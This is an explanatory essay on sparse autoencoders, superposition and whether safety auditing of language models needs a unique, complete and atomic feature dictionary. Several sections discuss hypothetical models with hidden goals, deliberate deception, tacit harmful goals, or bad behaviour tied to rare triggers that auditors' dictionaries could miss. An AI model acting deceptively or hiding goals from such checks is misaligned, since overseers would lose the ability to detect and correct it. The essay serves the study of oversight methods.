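# Whether Interpretability for Safety Requires a Canonical Feature Basis

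## What a canonical feature basis would be

A canonical feature basis would be the one correct set of units into which researchers could break down a neural network's internal activity. Everyone who looked for it by sound methods would find the same units, no unit would be missing, and none would divide into simpler ones. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. No one has produced such a set for a large language model. Researchers disagree about whether one exists and whether people checking models for dangerous behaviour would need it.

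### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. The activation had 512 entries in the layer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues analyzed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and has several thousand in large models. One can picture an activation with 512 entries as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

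The raw numbers mean nothing to a reader. Interpretability researchers look instead for features, properties of the input that the network represents and that a person could name: the text is in Arabic, the sentence mentions tennis. A good deal of evidence suggests that networks represent many features as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". On this picture, if feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $z_i$, the activation is a weighted sum:

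$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \cdots$$

The formula makes "feature" look better defined than it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and warns against settling on one too early.

The easiest place to look for these directions is among the neurons, the individual hidden units of a layer's MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token by itself). The network applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions. In some image classifiers, researchers found neurons for curves or for dog heads. In language models, they mostly did not find neurons that each matched a single concept. One neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons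 polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could give each feature one of these and so store more features than it has neurons. The price is interference. If all directions have length one, reading off feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $d_i$ gives

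$$\langle d_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle d_i, d_j\rangle\, z_j ,$$

where the sum is noise from every other feature that happens to be active. The noise stays small as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in miniature by training small networks to squeeze five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at angles to one another. How far this carries over to full-sized models was, by their own account, very unclear.

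Why not train a network without superposition to begin with? Bricken and colleagues tried, and concluded that it would not help. Their argument uses a layer with a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the muddled neuron even where there is no superposition at all. So they left the language model as it was and searched for directions afterwards. A set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations is a dictionary. (Some researchers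 now think the field gave up on neurons too soon.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a larger one. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

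Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero, so that most entries stay off. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions, each weighted by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

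$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The sum after $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. Without a further rule, an SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by making its strengths tiny and its directions long, so designers commonly fix every direction at length one. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest entries for each activation.

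This procedure uses no human labels. Each entry of the finished dictionary is a latent, and researchers name it afterwards, typically by reading the texts on which it is most active. A latent may or may not match a feature that the network itself represents. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and varied the number of latents from 512 to 131,072.

They described the result as an "overcomplete linear basis", and the word "basis" has stuck, though the usage is loose. In linear algebra, a basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 directions, none of them a combination of the rest, so every point has exactly one set of coordinates. A dictionary of 131,072 directions in the same space cannot be a basis in this sense. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has three directions of length one, pointing east, north and halfway between them. The point one step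 east and one step north is east plus north, but it is also $\sqrt2$ times the diagonal, or any weighted average of those two combinations. The preference for few active latents has to select one combination, and it can fail to do so. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations to the same tolerance but activates different latents for some inputs.

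### Unique, complete and atomic

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, three latents replaced a single one for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They conjectured that such changes reflect an underlying, idealized set of "true features", which an SAE would return if its dictionary could grow without limit.

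*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines units as canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic. Its experiments gave evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find such units, but left open whether the units exist.

Uniqueness means that every sound method or training run arrives at the same set, apart from trivial differences. For example, Zhao (2026) notes in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that the order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, and so is their scale until someone fixes a convention. In practice, runs on the same data also differ in nontrivial ways. Uniqueness also depends on which methods count as sound, so two researchers who disagree about that will disagree about whether a set is unique.

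A complete set includes everything the network represents. Nobody has the true list to compare against, so researchers use indirect measures such as reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is a rough guide because it is averaged over tokens, and missing a feature that appears once in a million tokens barely changes the average.

Atomicity requires that no member splits into simpler meaningful members. It is the hardest of the three requirements to define. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog". If the world has no natural set of simple concepts, a dictionary can be atomic only relative to someone's choice of what counts as a part.

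### Coloured shapes

A small example shows why sparsity and atomicity can diverge. Olah took it from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe and used it in *Distributed Representations* (2023). Smith, and later Leask and colleagues, used it to argue against the hope that ever larger SAEs would find the true features.

Suppose a network processes one coloured shape at a time. The colour is red, green or blue, and the shape is a circle, square or triangle. The network represents each of these six features with its own unit vector, at right angles to the other five. A blue square then produces the activation $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$.

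An SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on every input, each at strength 1. It could also learn nine latents, one for each combination. The latent for "blue square" would then point along $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$, where dividing by $\sqrt2$ keeps its length at one, and it would fire alone with strength $\sqrt2$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only their sparsity penalties differ. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the six latents and about $1.41\lambda$ for the nine. If it counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, the counts are two and one. Either way, the loss is lower for the nine composites, although the network in the example was built from six parts.

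In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in a toy network that stored four features in two dimensions. Every input combined one feature from each of two pairs. Of five SAEs trained on the network, only one recovered any of the four intended features; the SAEs mostly learned combinations. A commenter objected that when features always occur in fixed pairs, the pairs are the real structure of the data, and Anders and colleagues accepted the criticism. The same objection applies to the coloured shapes. If no colour ever appears without a shape, it is unclear why "blue" should count as the part and "blue square" as the compound.

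In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the answer depends on what else the network sees. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" as a shorthand, but it wouldn't help them describe a tree on its own. If the network sometimes sees a patch of blue with no shape, or a square with no colour, the nine composites no longer cover every input. A dictionary with one latent per input would then need fifteen latents, nine for the combinations and six for the separate parts, while the original six latents could still represent everything. Composites are useful when the dictionary has room to spare, but not when space is short and the parts occur separately.

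Their main theorem gives conditions under which only one efficient dictionary exists. Suppose that activations really are sums of at most $K$ features from some fixed set, and that the inputs are rich enough: every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then no exact dictionary can use fewer latents per input than the original one, and an exact dictionary with fewer entries must on some input use at least twice as many. In the coloured-shapes example the richness condition fails, because blue and square always arrive at equal strength and so every blue square lands on the same spot. Let blue vary from faint to strong while the square stays put, and no single direction covers all the blue squares. (In a second experiment Anders and colleagues did let the strengths vary, and their SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly still. But their toy network stored its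 features as pairs of exactly opposite directions, an arrangement that the theorem's conditions rule out.)

The theorem assumes atomic features and does not show that real networks have them. Some evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one, which is more stability than the base64 example would suggest. But two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.7. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with plain "blue", so a compound could match one of its parts. Matching latents by the inputs on which they fire, which would distinguish those two, gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other, so most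 latents still had a counterpart but a third or more did not.

### How each property can fail alone

The three properties are independent, and the coloured shapes supply two of the three cases needed to show it.

The nine-latent dictionary fails only the atomicity condition. If every training run returns the same nine combinations, the set is unique, and it is complete, since it rebuilds every activation. But it is not atomic, because "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". Peng and colleagues point out an extreme version of this problem, in which two features always occur together and it would be impossible to disentangle them from the data.

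A dictionary can be incomplete even if every run finds the same latents and each latent is as simple as it can be. Suppose that triangles are rare and the dictionary has room for only five latents. Every run returns red, green, blue, circle and square, so the dictionary has no latent for triangles.

To see how uniqueness can fail, imagine two quantities that are both present on every input, with activations that spread evenly in all directions across a plane. Any two perpendicular axes reconstruct the plane perfectly, and no pair is simpler than another, so different runs will return different pairs. Sparsity normally prevents this. Zhao explains that if most inputs used one quantity at a time, the activations would cluster along two particular lines, and turning the axes away from those lines would make the code less sparse. This case is more open to dispute than the other two, because someone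 could reply that the plane itself is the atom and that asking for its true axes is a mistake.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

People who use interpretability for safety want to be able to say that a model contains a particular thing, such as a hidden goal or a representation of the fact that someone is testing it. They also want to be able to say that a model contains nothing like it.

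To show that a network contains a feature, one only has to find that feature. The uses that Bricken and colleagues list for a good decomposition include monitoring a network for one specific feature and demonstrating that it has learned a certain property of its data. Both depend on particular entries in a dictionary, regardless of the quality of the rest. But "contains" can mean more than one thing. Olah imagines a network with one unit for each coloured shape and none for colours alone. A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept, could still detect red by adding up all the units for red things. Although the network has this information, Olah doubts that it should be said to have a "red" feature.

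A claim that a model lacks something is a claim about everything in the model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought the most promising approach was to list all of its features. This would give them "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation" and a chance to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They expected any model that represents the world to have features for deception, since deceit is part of the world. The claim they had in mind was therefore that none of these features takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which a network produces particular behaviour, and supporting it would still require checking every deception feature.

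A claim of presence may not need a dictionary that is unique, complete or atomic, or it may depend on one of these properties, for instance if the feature cited as evidence disappears when the SAE is retrained. A claim of absence may need all three properties, or only completeness. An adequate dictionary, which keeps the information a given task needs without being canonical, might also be enough to support either kind of claim, as might methods that use no dictionary.

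## The view that safety needs a full list of features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, a strategy researchers call enumerative safety. The idea that safety might depend on a canonical basis grew out of this proposal. Chris Olah, one of their co-authors, returned to it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the long-term goals of mechanistic interpretability. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues explained why people would need to be able to understand each feature on such a list individually. All three works came mainly from the AI company Anthropic and describe their authors' hopes at the time. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since changed their priorities.

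### What its proponents hoped to gain

Developers usually test a model on a sample of inputs and report how often it fails. If a million prompts drawn at random from some source produce no lies, a statistician can be 95% confident that the rate for that source is below about three in a million. Olah wanted a different kind of claim. Let $\text{lies}(x)$ be 1 if the model deliberately lies on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the source of the test prompts. Testing supports the statement on the left, and a guarantee would be the statement on the right:

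$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\text{lies}(x)] \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{lies}(x)=0 \ \text{ for every possible } x$$

A safety guarantee has to cover the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the test. Nobody can check every input, but if a network has a finite number of features and all of its behaviour passes through them, checking the features would also cover untried inputs. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. It was very unclear even how to define "deliberately".

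Elhage and colleagues regarded listing the features and undoing superposition as essentially one problem. In a network without superposition, whose features line up with its neurons, a list of the neurons is a list of the features. Conversely, someone who had all the feature directions could use compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, to convert each activation into that of a larger network with one unit per feature. Superposition also rules out building the list by finding one feature, subtracting its direction and searching what remains, because subtracting one direction damages others that overlap with it.

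An alternative to listing every feature is to look for deception directly, by collecting activations from known examples of deceptive text and checking whether a new activation points in a similar direction. Elhage and colleagues warned that superposition makes this unreliable, since unrelated features can have overlapping directions. Olah worried more generally that direct searches tend to find what the searcher expects. For example, in an image classifier, the layers just before a dog-head detector contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on one of those layers can predict dog heads very accurately, although the network may not have formed a dog-head feature there yet.

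### The argument in premises

None of the three works sets the argument out step by step. In its simplest form it would be:

1. A model's features, acting through its circuits, produce all of its behaviour.
2. Researchers can list all of these features.
3. Researchers can judge each feature safe or unsafe by itself.
4. A model whose features are all safe is safe.

On this view, researchers can establish that a model is safe by checking each feature on the list. Elhage and colleagues would not have accepted this version, because they expected harmless models to have features for deception too. It is still the best place to start, because it shows where the argument uses each property of a canonical basis.

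The argument depends on the list being complete. If $F$ is the set of features in the model and $L$ is the list, then checking every item in $L$ proves something about every item in $F$ only if $L$ contains all of $F$. One dangerous feature missing from $L$ is enough to make the conclusion false. Without superposition, the model would have one feature per neuron, so the length of the list would be known in advance, but with superposition nobody knows when the list is complete. Elhage and colleagues thought a very large model might need a thousand or more times as many directions as it has neurons, many of them for very rare things. They pointed out that language models had information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

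Finding a long list of features takes considerable compute. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with a million latents, for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the model itself. Even in their tiny one-layer model, they kept finding rarer features as they made the dictionary larger, which suggested to them that more remained to be found.

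Atomicity makes it possible to judge one item at a time. The number of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of a layer, and Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" such a space without splitting it into independent parts. Suppose that a network represents ten attributes of an object, each with ten possible values. A list of the separate values has 100 entries. A list of every combination has ten billion, which is complete but too long for anyone to read. Entries can also be too coarse to judge. The single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary did not show that the network treats base64 that encodes ordinary text differently from other base64, which a reviewer worried about hidden messages would want to know.

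An atomic list could still be too long to read. Olah's main hope was that features come in families, so that a reader could understand the list through its structure, as one understands a large database. Earlier work at Anthropic had found neurons that seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language, and one can treat all of these as a single family with two variables. But judging a family as a whole assumes that no member differs from the rest in a way that matters. Olah also considered having AI systems read the list. That would help with the length, but the safety of one model would then depend on trust in another.

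The argument has no premise that the list is unique, and it does not need one. If one complete list contains only safe features and the other premises hold, the model is safe no matter what other lists exist. But suppose two methods produce two lists that both look complete, and reviewers find something dangerous on only one of them. Then either a list is incomplete or one of the other premises is false, and the reviewers cannot tell which from the lists alone.

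The proponents mostly assumed that the list of features is unique. Elhage and colleagues gave three definitions of a feature, but mainly had in mind a property that a large enough network will reliably give its own neuron. That definition presupposes that large networks would have the same features. Bricken and colleagues did offer some evidence of uniqueness. They trained a second copy of their language model from a different random starting point, gave it its own SAE, and matched each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. The latents were therefore more repeatable than the neurons, but the two dictionaries were still some way from identical.

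Although Bricken and colleagues used the phrase "true features", they also took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They thought some features might be curved surfaces in activation space instead of single directions, and no finite set of directions would be the one right description of such a surface. In that case, the question of how many features a network has might not be well posed.

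### Does all computation consist of features?

Even a perfect dictionary of features would describe everything a network does only if the network does everything by means of features. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2024 that enumerative safety assumes this. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but this doesn't show that they represent everything that way. Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network computes entirely with such directions and that each has a single meaning a person could understand in isolation. If both parts are true, a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network.

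Smith's main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. Someone choosing a legal chess move may picture the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. However many such pictures there are, something must eventually produce legal moves without consulting another statement of the rules. Similarly, a network might have circuits and rules of thumb that together move knights correctly, without any feature for how knights move.

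AlphaZero, for example, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave a better average result. Researchers can read some judgements about the strength of a position from its network, but there may be no place in the system where they could read the reason for this choice, because the reason is the whole search. Goals might work like this too. Many animals behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, and do it well, although nothing inside them represents that aim. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, reviewers could check every entry in a complete dictionary of its features and not find it.

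This argument shows that the first premise might be false, which is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it does not show that deception in language models is tacit. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and notes that the choice itself, as opposed to the reasons for it, probably has an explicit representation somewhere.

Smith also objects to judging features one at a time. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is a real variable with a simple job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at when the counter was active would struggle to say what it was for. If a network has features like this, a researcher could list them and still be unable to tell whether they were safe. Smith found a milder version of the problem when studying grammar in small language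 models. Some latents that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural looked much more specialised when Smith examined the texts on which they were most active, so a latent's meaning may depend on the circuit that uses it.

One commenter on the essay thought that existing techniques could not test the strong hypothesis, because they could not distinguish a network that does not compute with features from one that computes with features no human can understand. Smith replied that a counterexample would be a structure that clearly performs some computation but cannot be described in terms of single directions, and pointed to a paper that had found features needing more than one dimension. That result is a problem for a list of directions, but someone could list a two-dimensional feature as a single item, and Bricken and colleagues had already allowed for something similar.

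Smith also argued that if a network had one true set of features, large and well-tuned SAEs ought to converge on it, perhaps with a visible jump in performance at the right size. Smith knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. The partial matches between dictionaries that Peng and colleagues reported in 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, but they fall short of convergence. Smith later wrote that the essay should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" and that the view had once been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but was now much less so.

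### Harmless features in dangerous combinations

Another objection applies even if features account for everything a model does and the list of them is complete. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) argued that a system's danger does not lie in its individual features, just as one cannot tell from single atoms whether a molecule is poisonous. If a unit in an image model responds to guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might be good at spotting dangerous objects. Safety researchers worry about high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Situational awareness would probably draw on features for the date, the place and the user's needs. Each of these is harmless, and a model without them would be less useful.

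Soares makes a related argument about deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). If deceiving people would help a system reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one. It could do so by recombining general ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive on its own. Soares supports this with reasoning and an invented story, not an experiment, and is concerned with systems far more flexible than the models of 2023. Still, the possibility alone undermines the premise that a model is safe if all its features are safe.

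Elhage and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by making their claim about circuits instead of single features. Olah likewise expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about its circuits. Segerie replied that this is the same strategy in different words. This reply seems too quick, since a claim about circuits is a claim about combinations of features, and the objection was that such combinations were missing.

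The revision would make safety checks harder, however. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs, and most circuits of interest would involve more than two features. Researchers would not have to check every combination, because the network's weights show which features strongly affect which others. But they would have to specify which circuits are forbidden. They could list only dangers that someone had already thought of, so they would lose one attraction of the original list, which was that it might expose unforeseen dangers.

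In a published debate with Segerie, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius Discuss Interpretability* (2023), Lucius Bushnaq of the research organisation Apollo gave a more ambitious reply. Bushnaq agreed that most existing interpretability work was poor and blamed its choice of units. Bushnaq argued that someone with a record of every transistor in a laptop would make no progress by asking which transistor belonged to the web browser. They would first have to translate the record into program code, and could then study one function at a time. Bushnaq expected researchers could find a similar translation for a neural network from its mathematics, without assuming human concepts in advance. The translated version would behave exactly as the network does but be simpler.

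Networks generalise, which is the reason to expect that such a description exists. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial with as many parameters, fitted to the same text, would fail on any text outside that data, because it would amount to a lookup table. GPT-3 does much better, so the algorithm it has learned must in some sense be much shorter than its list of parameters. Segerie doubted that everything could be shortened in this way, since good chess players memorise many endgames. Bushnaq answered that one can treat stored facts as a database and set them aside.

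Bushnaq's argument makes it more plausible that a network has natural parts, but it does not show that these parts are features. It also does not show that we can judge the safety of each part separately, even if we can understand each part separately. For example, a function that deletes files is easy to understand, but whether it is dangerous depends on what calls it.

### What a partial list is worth

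A partial list of features may still be useful if a complete one is out of reach. Bricken and colleagues hoped that dictionaries would "fail gracefully", with a small dictionary showing the true features at low resolution and a larger one adding detail. An auditor could then read a few hundred broad entries and look more closely only at the worrying ones. A partial list can also reveal things no one thought to look for, such as the distinction Bricken and colleagues found when they examined base64 this way.

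Segerie judged that several projects to automatically label the neurons of image models had not changed how anyone makes such models safer. But most of those neurons had no simple explanation, so the projects were a poor test of what a list of good units could do. Segerie became somewhat more optimistic after Bricken and colleagues published their results. Smith also accepts that searching for explicit representations can be useful to someone who wants examples of worrying behaviour.

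A partial list is much weaker support for a claim that something is absent. Elhage and colleagues asked how much researchers should believe they understand a model when only some percentage of its neurons are interpretable. SAEs have the most trouble with rare features, so the missing features are not a random sample, and researchers cannot reliably estimate how many of them are dangerous from the features they have checked. A model that behaved badly only in response to an unusual trigger might well represent that trigger with one of the missing features.

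## The view that a dictionary must at least be reproducible

Suppose an auditor finds an SAE latent that fires whenever a model reads text resembling a safety test. A colleague trains a second SAE on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and finds no such latent. They can't tell from this whether the auditor discovered something about the model or about one training run.

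Some researchers therefore stop requiring completeness and atomicity but still require a practical form of uniqueness. They think safety evidence can come from a partial dictionary, but that evidence must not change with the random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should prioritize this kind of consistency and report it routinely. They accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but they want researchers to measure how stable those features are before basing safety claims on them. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability, the property that the data and assumptions fix a single answer, a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as overseeing or steering a model. They argue that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms in the same network, the two mechanisms cannot both be correct.

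In that argument, the two sets of latents are rival accounts, but they could also describe the same thing, just as two pairs of axes can describe one plane. Much of the disagreement about this position is over how often different sets of latents do.

### How much changes with the seed

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so anyone comparing two dictionaries must first pair up their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the corresponding rows of encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

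By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so the strictness of the threshold does not explain the low figures.

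Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when it fired with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable features, and in such cases dictionaries differ partly because each one is incomplete.

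The results depended heavily on the type of SAE. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, a newer design that keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, even when Paulo and Belrose compared them at equal sparsity. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older design. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents or a larger $k$. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme effect of $k$ in Pythia-70M, where about 64% of latents recurred in all three runs at $k=64$ but only 3.4% did at $k=256$. Most latents in the $k=256$ dictionary never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred.

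Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each latent in one SAE, calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if the fraction was 95% or more and unstable if it was 5% or less. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. In SAEs trained with the older penalty at similar sparsity, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but these SAEs accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. Choosing the more reproducible dictionary therefore means accepting a worse reconstruction. More training did not eliminate unstable latents in TopK SAEs, whose share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

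### What a consistency score can hide

Song and colleagues thought that the field had become too pessimistic about reproducibility. To measure it they proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $a'_1,\dots,a'_n$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert},$$

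where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best pairing. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, scale and sign of their entries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. For each type of SAE, the researchers had tried various settings and kept the one with the highest score, so 0.80 shows what is achievable, not what a typical SAE delivers.

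Two runs can have a mean similarity of 0.80 even when the one latent that matters is not reproduced. For example, if a dictionary has three latents whose best matches in a second run have similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.46, the mean is 0.80, but the third latent has no real counterpart. An auditor who cited that latent as evidence of a hidden goal could not tell from the mean that it was missing from the second run.

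The real dictionaries looked somewhat like this. About five-sixths of the matched pairs had similarities above 0.58, and a language model rated the similarity of the latents' descriptions in these pairs at 8.3 out of 10 on average. For the remaining sixth, the average ratings were 4.1 or lower. The rarest latents, which fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A latent for an unusual trigger would probably be rare.

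Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than SAEs with the older penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, reported the opposite. Song and colleagues point out that their penalty-trained SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average consistency. The studies also used different training recipes and scores, so it seems unwise to generalize from either ranking.

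Low consistency between training runs does not prove that a dictionary has missed anything. In an experiment with artificial data, Song and colleagues built activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because each run had found nearly all the features and then used its spare latents differently.

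High consistency does not prove that a dictionary reflects the network, either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal solution of the usual training objective must satisfy. One is that no latent is active only when another particular latent is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for all base64 text and a latent for digits in base64, because the second would be active only when the first was. As a result, a broad concept will tend to split into narrower ones whether or not the network stores the broad one. Different training runs could all show the same split because they share an objective.

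As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. This suggests that agreement between seeds depends a good deal on what the network has learned, and that it is a better filter than a plausible description.

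### When the data fix a single dictionary

Write the activations as the columns of a matrix $X$, the dictionary's directions as the columns of $D$, and the strengths of the latents for each activation as the columns of $Z$. A perfect dictionary satisfies $X = DZ$. But for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$DZ = (DM)(M^{-1}Z),$$

so $DM$ is another dictionary that fits the data equally well. Infinitely many dictionaries do. Sparsity rules out most of them, because multiplying by $M^{-1}$ generally makes the codes less sparse.

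The classical theory starts with an easier problem. Given a fixed dictionary, when does an activation have only one sparse code? The answer uses a quantity called the spark, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define as

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z\rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\},$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. The spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one direction is a combination of the others. If $\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2m$, every code with at most $m$ active latents is unique. The proof takes two lines. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries. No non-zero vector that sparse can satisfy the equation, so $z = z'$.

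For example, the dictionary of directions pointing east, north and halfway between them has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are linearly independent but all three together are not. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be, which is why the point one step east and one step north had several descriptions.

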